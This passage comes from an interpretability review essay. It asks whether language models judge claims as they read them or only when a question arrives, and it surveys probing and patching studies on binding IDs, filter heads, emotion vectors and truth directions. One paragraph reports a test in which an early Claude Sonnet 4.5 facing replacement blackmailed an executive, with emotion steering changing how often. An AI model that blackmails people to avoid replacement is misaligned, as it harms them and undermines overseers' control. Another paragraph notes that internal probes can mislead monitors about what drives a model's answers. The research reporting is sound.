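| ID of the right drink (answer pointer) | Last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The drink itself (answer payload) | Last token of the prompt | After 56 |

To find the address, Prakash and colleagues reversed only the order of the two story sentences. They copied the state at each drink from the reversed story into the same drink's position in the original, so only the drink's place in the order differed. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model name the other drink. The address at "beer" now referred to the second character and the second container, so a pointer for Bob's bottle led to "coffee".

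Prakash and colleagues also swapped the IDs at the characters and containers. This changed the model's answer only when they held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new IDs reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the model gave its original answer. A lookup system should behave this way, but there is no reason to expect it from a model that simply carried the drink forward.

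### An answer that neither run gave

The best evidence for the answer pointer comes from a patching experiment. Suppose a story mentions beer and then coffee, and the model is asked what is in Carla's cup. The answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another version, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. After layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the last token held the word itself.

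Beer was not the answer in either run, and the tea story did not mention it, so the copied state could not have contained the word. The result makes sense if the copied state meant "the first drink" and the later layers looked up the first drink in the coffee story.

This patch distinguishes between the hypotheses because a copied word could not have produced "beer", whereas every view predicts the same change for the swap of "Canberra" for "Sydney". Swapping whole states worked as well as swapping a learned part of them, so the result does not depend on a trained direction, which might work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

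One weakness is that beer was the only other drink in the story, so any disturbance that stopped the model from answering "coffee" might have made it answer "beer". But a general disturbance would be unlikely to do this so consistently, and only in these layers. Prakash and colleagues also found both lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B using stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

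### When one character can watch the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model forms a *visibility ID* at the sentence with this information and uses it at later positions in a third lookback. They patched states from stories in which one character could observe the other into versions in which that character could not.

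Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both places together changed it. A lookback explains this gap, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The payload's contents are less certain, but Prakash and colleagues suspect that it identifies the observed character.

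They found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, but the information lay in different directions of the hidden states. A probe trained to read pointers in one kind of story might therefore fail on another, even if the model uses the same procedure for both.

### Tags that tie facts together

The idea of an ordering ID builds on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They asked how a model keeps track of who lives where when it reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds the same tag, a *binding ID*, to the two members of each pair:

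$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is a person, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ vectors represent the person and the country, and the $b$ vectors represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over 500 examples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then swapped only the tags on the two countries in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the tags on the people instead had nearly the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

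Tags estimated from one task also work on others. In a version of the capitals task with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, tags from the same task gave 88%, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task about fruits gave 80%. Tags from a task with longer attributes gave only 47%, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism.

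A binding ID doesn't record whether a claim is true. It would tie Australia to Sydney as firmly as to Canberra. On the on-demand view, token 500 likewise stores the claim without a judgment. However, the capitals task doesn't show when the model makes further inferences. The answer to the question about Bob is "Bangkok", which never appears in the text. The model could add Bangkok to its state at "Thailand" while reading, or derive it after finding "Thailand" again. Similarly, it could work out that the claim about Sydney is false either while reading or when asked.

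*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that, in longer lists, order identifies items well near the beginning and end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also used a *lexical* mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and a *reflexive* one, which points directly to the item.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, located order and lexical information inside individual attention heads of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Their prompts placed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. For each head, they compared how the query $q$ at the last token varied with the keys $k$ of matching and non-matching boxes:

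$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\big].$$

Anything unrelated to the match cancels in the subtraction, and the main directions of what remains show which parts of the query and key have to agree. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. Swapping either component between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect. The two components don't explain all of the attention score, but they show that attention computes part of it by matching pointers to addresses.

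### Finding a claim from far away

A pointer built from "first" and "second" would be of little use in a guide with 300 claims. To find out what attention uses at longer distances, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as it read novels. The heads whose distant reading best predicted the next word copied from an earlier occurrence of the current word. Most of these *retrieval heads* were in layers 15 to 22 of 32, and the model used the same layers to read a fact planted far back in the text.

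The model could find a distant passage if the question used a distinctive word from it. If the question only described the passage, retrieval worked 95% of the time at short range but no more than 16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. When there were several similar passages, the right one also had to be in the cache when the model processed the question's key word. If Oskin added it afterwards, the model did not use it until it processed the question again.

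The question "Is Sydney really the capital of Australia?" shares three distinctive words with the guide's claim, so the model has a good chance of finding the claim and checking it. To work out an answer to "Does this guide contain any mistakes?", which shares none of those words, the model would have to check hundreds of claims without any clue to which one is wrong. A recorded verdict would help most with this kind of question, but searching for "a mistake" is also a search by description, so over a long distance the verdict might be as hard to find as the claim.

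### Updated step by step or assembled late

Some judgments depend on several passages. If a guide gives a museum's opening hours and later changes them twice, a model could update its record with each change or combine all three statements when a user asks. Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 1 contains the".

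They trained two sets of probes on the last token. *Global* probes predicted which box each object was in, and *local* probes predicted whether each object was in the box being queried. In CodeLlama-13B, local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where chance is 50%. Global probes stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The last token therefore held the contents of the queried box, but linear probes could not read an overview of the other boxes from it.

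Probes also did not find a box's updated contents at the sentence describing the change, where the model might have stored them. The model did not seem to replay the changes one by one in successive layers, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the query is clear. However, the model could spread a record of each box's contents over many positions or store it in a form that linear probes miss.

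Training can produce a different procedure. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to report the order of a set of objects after every shuffle in a sequence. The models combined neighboring shuffles in a hierarchy, using the fact that

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3),$$

where each $a$ is one shuffle. Each layer can double the length of the stretch it covers, so about seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. Some models also used a shortcut that ruled out some of the possible orders first. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models simulated the shuffles one at a time. These models did compute an up-to-date state at every position, but training required them to output one there. Ordinary text rarely makes that demand, and in the box task the model can also return to the names of the objects in the text, which Tang and colleagues suggest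 may reduce the incentive to keep a running record.

Even in the box task, CodeLlama recorded something as it read. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", it put a "remove tag" on the word "jar", which later made it less likely to name the jar. Erasing the tag at that word in early layers made the model list the jar again. The tag forms before the query, so the model could not have worked out the tag on demand.

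The tag is also crude, because it applies to the object wherever it is. Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that the usual tests miss. In one test, the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which has none. CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, the models left out the other one too in 56% and 27% of cases, respectively. Erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of these failures.

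Probes at the box number found a more accurate record. They could identify which object had left which box, although this signal weakened as the number of changes grew. Erasing this record did not change whether the model named the removed object. A monitor that read it would have shown the model tracking the boxes well, even though the model's answers depended on the crude tag.

The remove tag means "this no longer applies," which is close to a judgment that an earlier statement is out of date. It is therefore the best evidence in this area against the strict view that the model makes judgments only when asked. Its errors show one drawback of recording a result before the question is asked.

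### When the question comes first

When the question comes first, a model can evaluate each item as it processes the text. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-70B to find the fruit in short lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". They compared placing the request before the list with placing it after.

When the request came at the end of the prompt, a small set of attention heads, called *filter heads*, selected the item. Their queries at the end of the prompt represented the criterion "is a fruit", and the keys of the items represented what each item was. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied these queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from another list, the model chose the fruit in that list 86% of the time. Disabling the 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of all the heads, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%,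 while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

When the request came first, copying the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read and storing a flag for whether the item matched. They tested this by replacing each item's hidden states with states for the same word from a neutral text, which would contain no flag. Accuracy fell to 46% when the request came first and stayed at 96% when it came last.

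The researchers also flagged one item as the right answer by replacing its states with those from a prompt in which it was right, and replacing the other items' states with those from prompts in which they were wrong. When the request came first, the model chose the flagged item even though it did not fit the request, but when the request came last, the flag made almost no difference.

The same model can record a result or work it out on demand, depending on whether the request comes first or last in the prompt. It was right 99.3% of the time in both orders, so we can't tell from its answers which method it used. The model can also use both methods together. Queries from prompts with the request first still carried some of the criterion, and they selected the matching item about 40% of the time when copied into prompts with the request last.

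The order of the task and the text explains some of the apparent conflict between the recording and on-demand views. In the banana and World War II prompts, the task came first, so we would expect Claude 3.5 Haiku to record results as it read. The user's question about the travel guide comes last, which favors the on-demand method, at least for selecting items from a list.

But the on-demand method still relies on what the model stored while reading. To find the fruit, filter heads need a key at "Peach" that already identifies it as a fruit, so only the selection happens on demand. Falsehood could work the same way, with "Sydney" carrying a falsehood signal that a later query matches. Sen Sharma and colleagues give some examples of filter heads selecting false information in ordinary text, which would fit this possibility.

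The stored properties are also incomplete. The filter heads that found fruit worked well for people's professions, but their success rate was 58% for the country of a landmark, 50% for a person's nationality and 4% for rhymes. The rates for landmarks and nationalities rose by about ten percentage points when an opening phrase prompted the model to recall the relevant information as it read the list. Repeating an entire prompt often improves answers, possibly for a similar reason, since the question is already in the context when the model reads the second copy.

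It is also unclear how well these results apply to the question "Does this guide contain any mistakes?". When Sen Sharma and colleagues asked whether a list contained any kitchen appliance, disabling the filter heads for that task left accuracy at 98.6%. The model must have another way to check whether a text contains something, but they did not identify it.

### What the lookback study leaves open

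The stories about Bob and Carla contain no claim for the model to check against its own knowledge. The answer is usually a word in the text that the model has to find. To recognize the guide's mistake, the model must also compare "Sydney" with what it learned in training, and Prakash and colleagues did not study that kind of step. Because the payload can be anything, a lookback could bring "Sydney" to the end of the prompt for comparison, or it could equally bring back a verdict stored at token 500. A stored judgment can also serve as the address, much as Haiku's "correct answer" features helped its attention heads find the right option.

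The payloads and addresses are results of earlier computation. By layer 38, the state at "beer" links the drink to the first character and the first container, a link the word alone does not provide. The model also forms the visibility ID before it reaches the question. This is consistent with the on-demand view, which allows for stored facts and pointers. But once a model stores the fact that Carla could not see Bob's actions, it has most of what it needs to judge that Carla does not know what is in the bottle. The evidence does not establish that the model makes that judgment only when asked.

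The experiments would also have missed any judgment irrelevant to the question, because Prakash and colleagues looked for changes in the model's answer about the containers. If Llama-3-70B had also marked one of the sentences as implausible, swapping that mark along with the rest of the state would probably have left the answer unchanged.

The prompt began with instructions to track each character's beliefs, which indicated the kind of question to come but not which character or container it would be about. The order of the prompt strongly affected how Llama-70B handled lists, so these instructions may have influenced what the model stored at each drink. Moving them to the end of the prompt would test whether the model still builds the same addresses when it reads the story without a stated purpose.

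## The view that judgments appear where they matter and are fetched again by attention

If a model registers at token 500 that "Sydney" is wrong, then under the local view this signal should fade during the text about hotels and trains and return at the user's question. A transformer has little need to keep the signal active in between, because attention can reach token 500 directly from any later position. Carrying the judgment through 4,499 neutral tokens would take up room in the residual stream that the model could use to predict the next word.

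The main evidence for this view concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for signals of emotion inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without taking a position on whether the model feels anything. They concluded that the signals mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, rather than the lasting state of any one character. Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), explains that when Claude writes a story, the signals track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's at the end.

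### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "terrified". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all, under instructions never to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the model on these stories and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

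$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'} .$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which the model's states vary in emotionally neutral conversations. To measure an emotion at any position, they projected the hidden state there onto that emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

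A vector made this way might respond to vocabulary rather than meaning, since stories about fear often mention racing hearts and sweaty palms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode emotions from text, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point. Decoding an emotion from such texts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the emotion itself.

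Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence from prompts that are nearly identical. In one example, a cheerful user says they have just taken Tylenol and all the pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg in one version to a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" signal was stronger for the larger dose, even when measured on the user's own words. Since the user says "I feel really great right now", the signal reflected the model's assessment of the danger rather than the user's mood.

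A study of emotions bears on judgments about earlier text because in both cases the model has to combine what it reads with what it learned in training. The user never mentions that 8,000 mg is dangerous, and there is no mention in the travel guide that its claim about Sydney is false.

### Where the signals appear

The first location experiment varied one word near the start of a message. A user writes that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" signal differed most in the early layers at the word "hard" or "good". Over the shared sentence about the party, the signal was almost the same in the early layers but still differed in the late layers. The late-layer difference peaked at "throwing", the second word of the sentence, and continued at a low level through the rest. It became very pronounced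 at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

The Tylenol prompts showed a similar pattern. Early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" signal at the digit. The difference grew in later layers, as the model combined the dose with the surrounding words, and it peaked sharply at the same colon. A related experiment compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the signal had dropped to near zero in the negated version. Late layers therefore seem to represent what a passage means in context, so we would expect to find judgments there.

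Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the signal at the colon belongs to the user's message or to the coming reply. They wrote eight prompts that call for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's, such as one in which the user has put all of their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The emotion signals at the period near the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the colon ($r=0.11$). The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and measured the signals there. These correlated more strongly with the signals at the colon ($r=0.87$) than with those at the user's period ($r=0.59$).

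These correlations account for about 76% and 35% of the variance, so the colon is a much better guide to the reply. But all three views predict a signal at the colon, since it is the last position before the reply. The party sentence tests the local view more directly, and the result was mixed, since the signal weakened over 15 words but did not disappear. The local view allows for some signal in that sentence, because the mood of the marriage is also relevant to how a reader understands the party.

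In the last of these experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for an emotion signal that returns when a person is mentioned again. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that mentions both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" signal was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the signal for the other person's emotion stayed low. Retrieval by attention would produce this pattern, because the state at "her" contains little beyond the word itself in early layers, and later layers add what attention has found about the person.

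Unlike Prakash and colleagues, who traced the attention heads behind lookbacks, Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace the heads involved. The text also named each person's emotion, so the model could have used attention to retrieve the word "calm" and then produced the signal afresh, or to retrieve an emotion signal stored at the earlier position. The first possibility would fit the on-demand view just as well.

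### A signal on an option changes a later choice

A separate experiment gives causal evidence that a signal at one position can affect a decision made at a later one. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then repeated the comparisons with an emotion vector added to the hidden states at the words describing some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

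The model made its choice at a later token, so the changed states at the activity must have influenced that choice through attention. "Correct answer" features similarly helped Claude 3.5 Haiku find the right option in a multiple-choice question. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that some attention heads may attend to an option because of the positive or negative signal on it. The signal correlated about equally well with the model's preferences at every layer they examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

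However, the steering changed the model's interpretation of the activity as well as its rating. Even at a somewhat lower strength than the one used for the choices, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The words "Would you prefer" also came before the options, so the text had already indicated that a comparison would be needed. The experiment shows that later positions can use an emotion signal stored earlier, but not that the model stores one when the preceding text hasn't indicated a need for it.

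Other steering experiments had large effects but didn't show where the model reads the signal. In one scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to replace it and found compromising information about the executive in charge. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from it lowered it to zero. Because the researchers steered throughout the test, the result shows that the signal affects behavior, but not whether the state lasts or the model produces it again at each step.

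### A search for a constantly active state

The story vectors could be local simply because of how the researchers made them. Each is an average over text in which the emotion shows in a character's behavior, so it may miss an emotion that a character has but isn't showing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that would read a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment.

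They generated texts under five conditions, each with an opening passage that describes how a character feels. They extracted hidden states from that character's turns and trained a single logistic regression probe on all five conditions to identify which of 15 emotions the opening had described. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. They tested the probe on a held-out 10% of the data.

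| Condition | What the character does after the opening passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Speaks in a way that fits the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hidden | Displays a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | Has an everyday conversation about something else | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, story writing | Tells a story whose characters show another emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | Talks about someone else's different emotion | 0.826 |

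The probe did better when a character discussed another person's emotion than when the character expressed their own. Its accuracy may overstate the evidence for a lasting state, because a model wrote most of the conversations after being told which emotion to hide, and it may have left clues in the wording. The neutral-topic condition is the best check on this, since its conversations came from an existing set of everyday dialogues and only the opening passage was new. Accuracy there was by far the lowest, though still nearly six times chance.

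Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large set of natural documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the signal was very weak throughout. In the same kind of check, the passages that most activated the story vectors had clearly illustrated the right emotions. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated texts. They wrote that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or "implicitly in the model's key and value vectors", where attention can recall it when needed.

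A related attempt to isolate hidden emotions also found a more local representation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another, such as a man who is privately desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague. They wrote 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairings of 15 emotions. The resulting "anger" vector was most active when speakers said things like "I am not angry" when they might well have been. Steering with such a vector usually made a speaker deny the emotion. The vector seems to represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather than a hidden emotion that persists through the conversation.

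### What the search could have missed

The probe was linear, so it could detect only information that lies along a fixed direction. It would miss a speaker's emotion if the model stored it in combinations of features that no single direction captures. It could also miss a linear signal if it was trained on the wrong texts. The check on natural documents has a related weakness. Few of them state a character's emotion and then show that character in an unrelated conversation, so a probe for such a state might have little to detect.

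Sofroniew and colleagues' results show how easily a signal could seem to disappear when it has only changed direction. In a further set of dialogues, they gave the user and the assistant separate emotions and built one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. A researcher who tracked only the current-speaker vectors from the user's message into the reply would see the user's emotion vanish, even though the model's states during the reply still carried information about it in another direction. A falsehood signal could also seem to vanish if it changes direction after the sentence ends.

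These second vectors aren't necessarily evidence of a lasting record of the other speaker's emotion, though. Steering the assistant with the vector for "the other speaker is afraid" made it offer reassurance, and steering with the one for "the other speaker is angry" made it apologize. The vectors seem to include information about how the current speaker should react, which is relevant to the next words.

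If a character's desperation is implicit in the cached keys and values, that information was in the residual stream at some earlier position, perhaps where the opening passage described it. A probe on a later, neutral token would miss it. The earlier entries could contain a finished judgment or just the facts needed to make one. Failing to find a constant signal is therefore evidence against the judgment being copied onto neutral tokens, but not against it being recorded at the original position. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment at commas, which fits this kind of storage.

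Researchers studying other kinds of information have also failed to find a running overview at the latest token. Tang and colleagues used linear probes on the box task and found none in Llama-3.1-70B, which matches the result for the smaller CodeLlama-13B.

### Results from open models

Anthropic released neither the story collection nor the code, and outside researchers cannot examine Sonnet 4.5's hidden states, so several have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) found that emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also detect emotions that a prompt only implies and respond when only a number in the prompt changes. Signals like the one in the Tylenol test are therefore not unique to Claude. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with 1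 to 8 billion parameters and examined how differences in method can distort comparisons between models.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' method for making their vectors. Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training, with a newly generated set of 205,200 stories. The emotions had much the same arrangement as in Claude. The main axis separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original.

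The findings about location have less support. Hollowell tested whether the vectors could identify the emotion implied by each of 12 short scenarios, using the last token of the user's message rather than the colon before the reply. The correct emotion did not score highest for any scenario. Correcting for the vectors' different baselines put it in the top 15 for all 12, but Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed and doesn't count the result as a finding. Hollowell describes the original study's token-level findings as still unreplicated in Gemma.

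Hollowell also found that the exact position of a signal may not be very informative. For 52.6% of the emotion vectors, the token with the strongest activation in a large set of documents was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". When a top document did contain the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme values. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, which suggests that the vectors are better for locating a passage than a token. This problem affects the party and Tylenol experiments less because they compare the same position in two nearly identical texts.

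Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, provide some evidence against a strictly local view. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In a separate run, the model read the stories without being asked about emotions. Linear probes on the last token of each sentence in that run predicted the ratings well, including on stories the probes had not been trained on.

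The model therefore represents more than the emotion of the current phrase: at the end of each sentence, it has something close to a running assessment of the story, before anyone asks for one. This is still compatible with a looser local view, because a story's mood helps predict its next sentence, and a new sentence often determines most of the mood. A better test would insert several emotionally flat sentences after a tragedy and check whether the probe still recovered the earlier sadness.

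### From emotions to falsehood and harm

It is unclear how well these results carry over to judgments of truth or harm. A character's mood, like the tone of a film review, helps predict later text more than the falsity of one claim does. If even emotion signals fade on neutral text, a falsehood signal might fade faster. But a permanent mark on a false claim would stay accurate, whereas a mark on a character would become outdated when the character's mood changed.

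A harmful request usually remains relevant until the model has replied. On the local view, a harm signal could therefore stay active from the request to the end of the answer. We'd expect the same pattern if the model had recorded the judgment and copied it forward. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would need a long stretch of text for which the request clearly doesn't matter.

This points to a weakness in the local view. It predicts a signal wherever the judgment is relevant, but Sofroniew and colleagues had no separate measure of relevance. Without one, a signal on the party sentence can be explained by saying the judgment was relevant there, and its absence elsewhere by saying it wasn't needed. One solution would be to delete the signal at each position and measure how much worse the model predicts the following words. If the signal stayed strong over hundreds of tokens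 where deleting it made no difference, the local view would be wrong about that judgment.

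## Does a judgment of falsehood form unprompted, and does later text change it?

Researchers can test whether a model registers a false claim unprompted by giving it a statement with no question and looking for a truth signal at the end of the statement.

### Truth directions in plain statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested three LLaMA-2 models on short, uncontroversial statements written from templates, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They saved the hidden state at the period ending each statement. They plotted these states along the two directions of greatest variation, which they found without using the true and false labels. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate groups.

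The signal was clearer at the period than at the last word, where the largest differences sometimes came from the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. In the travel guide, the best place to look may therefore be the period after "Sydney", at token 501.

To build a probe, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

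$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}} .$$

In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified translations of Spanish words as right or wrong with more than 95% accuracy. The probes must therefore have learned more than facts about numbers.

They also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. Each prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third followed by "This statement is:". The researchers added $\theta$ to the states at the end of the third statement when it was false. With $D$ for the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", they measured

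$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}} .$$

A value of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97, on the matching measure, when subtracted from true ones. Because the direction came from statements about cities, it couldn't have supplied the right translation of a Spanish word.

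But the labelled examples had already set the task of judging each statement. The signal can be decoded when the model reads plain text, but the evidence that it is causal comes from prompts that set the task first. Llama-70B handled lists very differently depending on whether the request came before or after them, so we can't assume that the causal result holds for text the model hasn't been asked about. Even with the task set first, patching showed storage at the end of the statement in the largest LLaMA-2 model for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

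### What else a truth probe might detect

The truth probes must detect something more than how likely a statement is, because probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Among the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the statement. For negated statements, though, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

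In steering experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 at making false translations pass as true, better than several of the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result, which shows that a direction can change a model's true/false judgments without representing truth. They also concede that testing on simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

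A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly, but it misclassified nearly every negated statement. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. An early-layer probe could therefore flag the true sentence "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" as false.

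Language models may not have a single truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 at detecting answers the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

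Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist. Steering along the specialized directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general one made it slightly worse. The model may therefore barely use the direction that works across the most topics.

### Asking about a statement changes the direction

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests one reason a truth signal might form in plain text, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true ones. But a language model may not use the same signal to answer a later question. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". Probes could classify simple factual statements as true or false in both cases, but the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. In some layers, a probe trained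 on bare statements lost much of its accuracy when the question was present. The prompts also ended in different punctuation, but a control with matching punctuation gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge.

One explanation, which fits the recording view, is that the model judges the statement either way but encodes the result differently when the prompt calls for an answer. Another, which fits the on-demand view, is that the probe on bare statements detects something correlated with truth, such as a familiar pairing of city and country, and the model judges the statement only when asked. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

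The signal depended on how hard a claim was to check. Probes on bare statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82 for claims about how many of five cities are in a given country. They could separate correct from incorrect sums with one operation, but only in later layers, and this became harder with two and then three operations.

The claim about Sydney is easy to check. Haiku's concordance heads could check a comparable claim about a banana in a single attention step. A claim that three of the five museums in the guide open on Mondays would be much harder, and the model may not judge it while reading. Asking the model about it may not help either. Even when the question came first, the AUROC for three-operation sums was only 0.59, so these models may be unable to check such claims in one pass.

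### Does a later claim depend on the judgment of an earlier one?

If a model records that a sentence is false, this should affect how it treats claims that depend on that sentence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pairs of related statements. In one pair, the premise describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The prompt calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect", and a probe then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. A second set of pairs uses school science questions, whose answers a model might already have learned.

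These are the average estimates for Llama2-7b from a probe trained on hypotheses without any premise:

| Hypothesis | After a premise called "correct" | After the same premise called "incorrect" | With no premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, supported by the premise | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Science, contradicted by the premise | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Picture, supported by the premise | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
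| Picture, contradicted by the premise | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The probe clearly responds to context, even though its training included none. Schouten and colleagues counted several kinds of error in how it responds. The simplest is a change in the wrong direction, such as a lower estimate after a supporting premise. For the others, they divided the size of the error by the premise effect,

$$PE=p(h\mid q^{+})-p(h),$$

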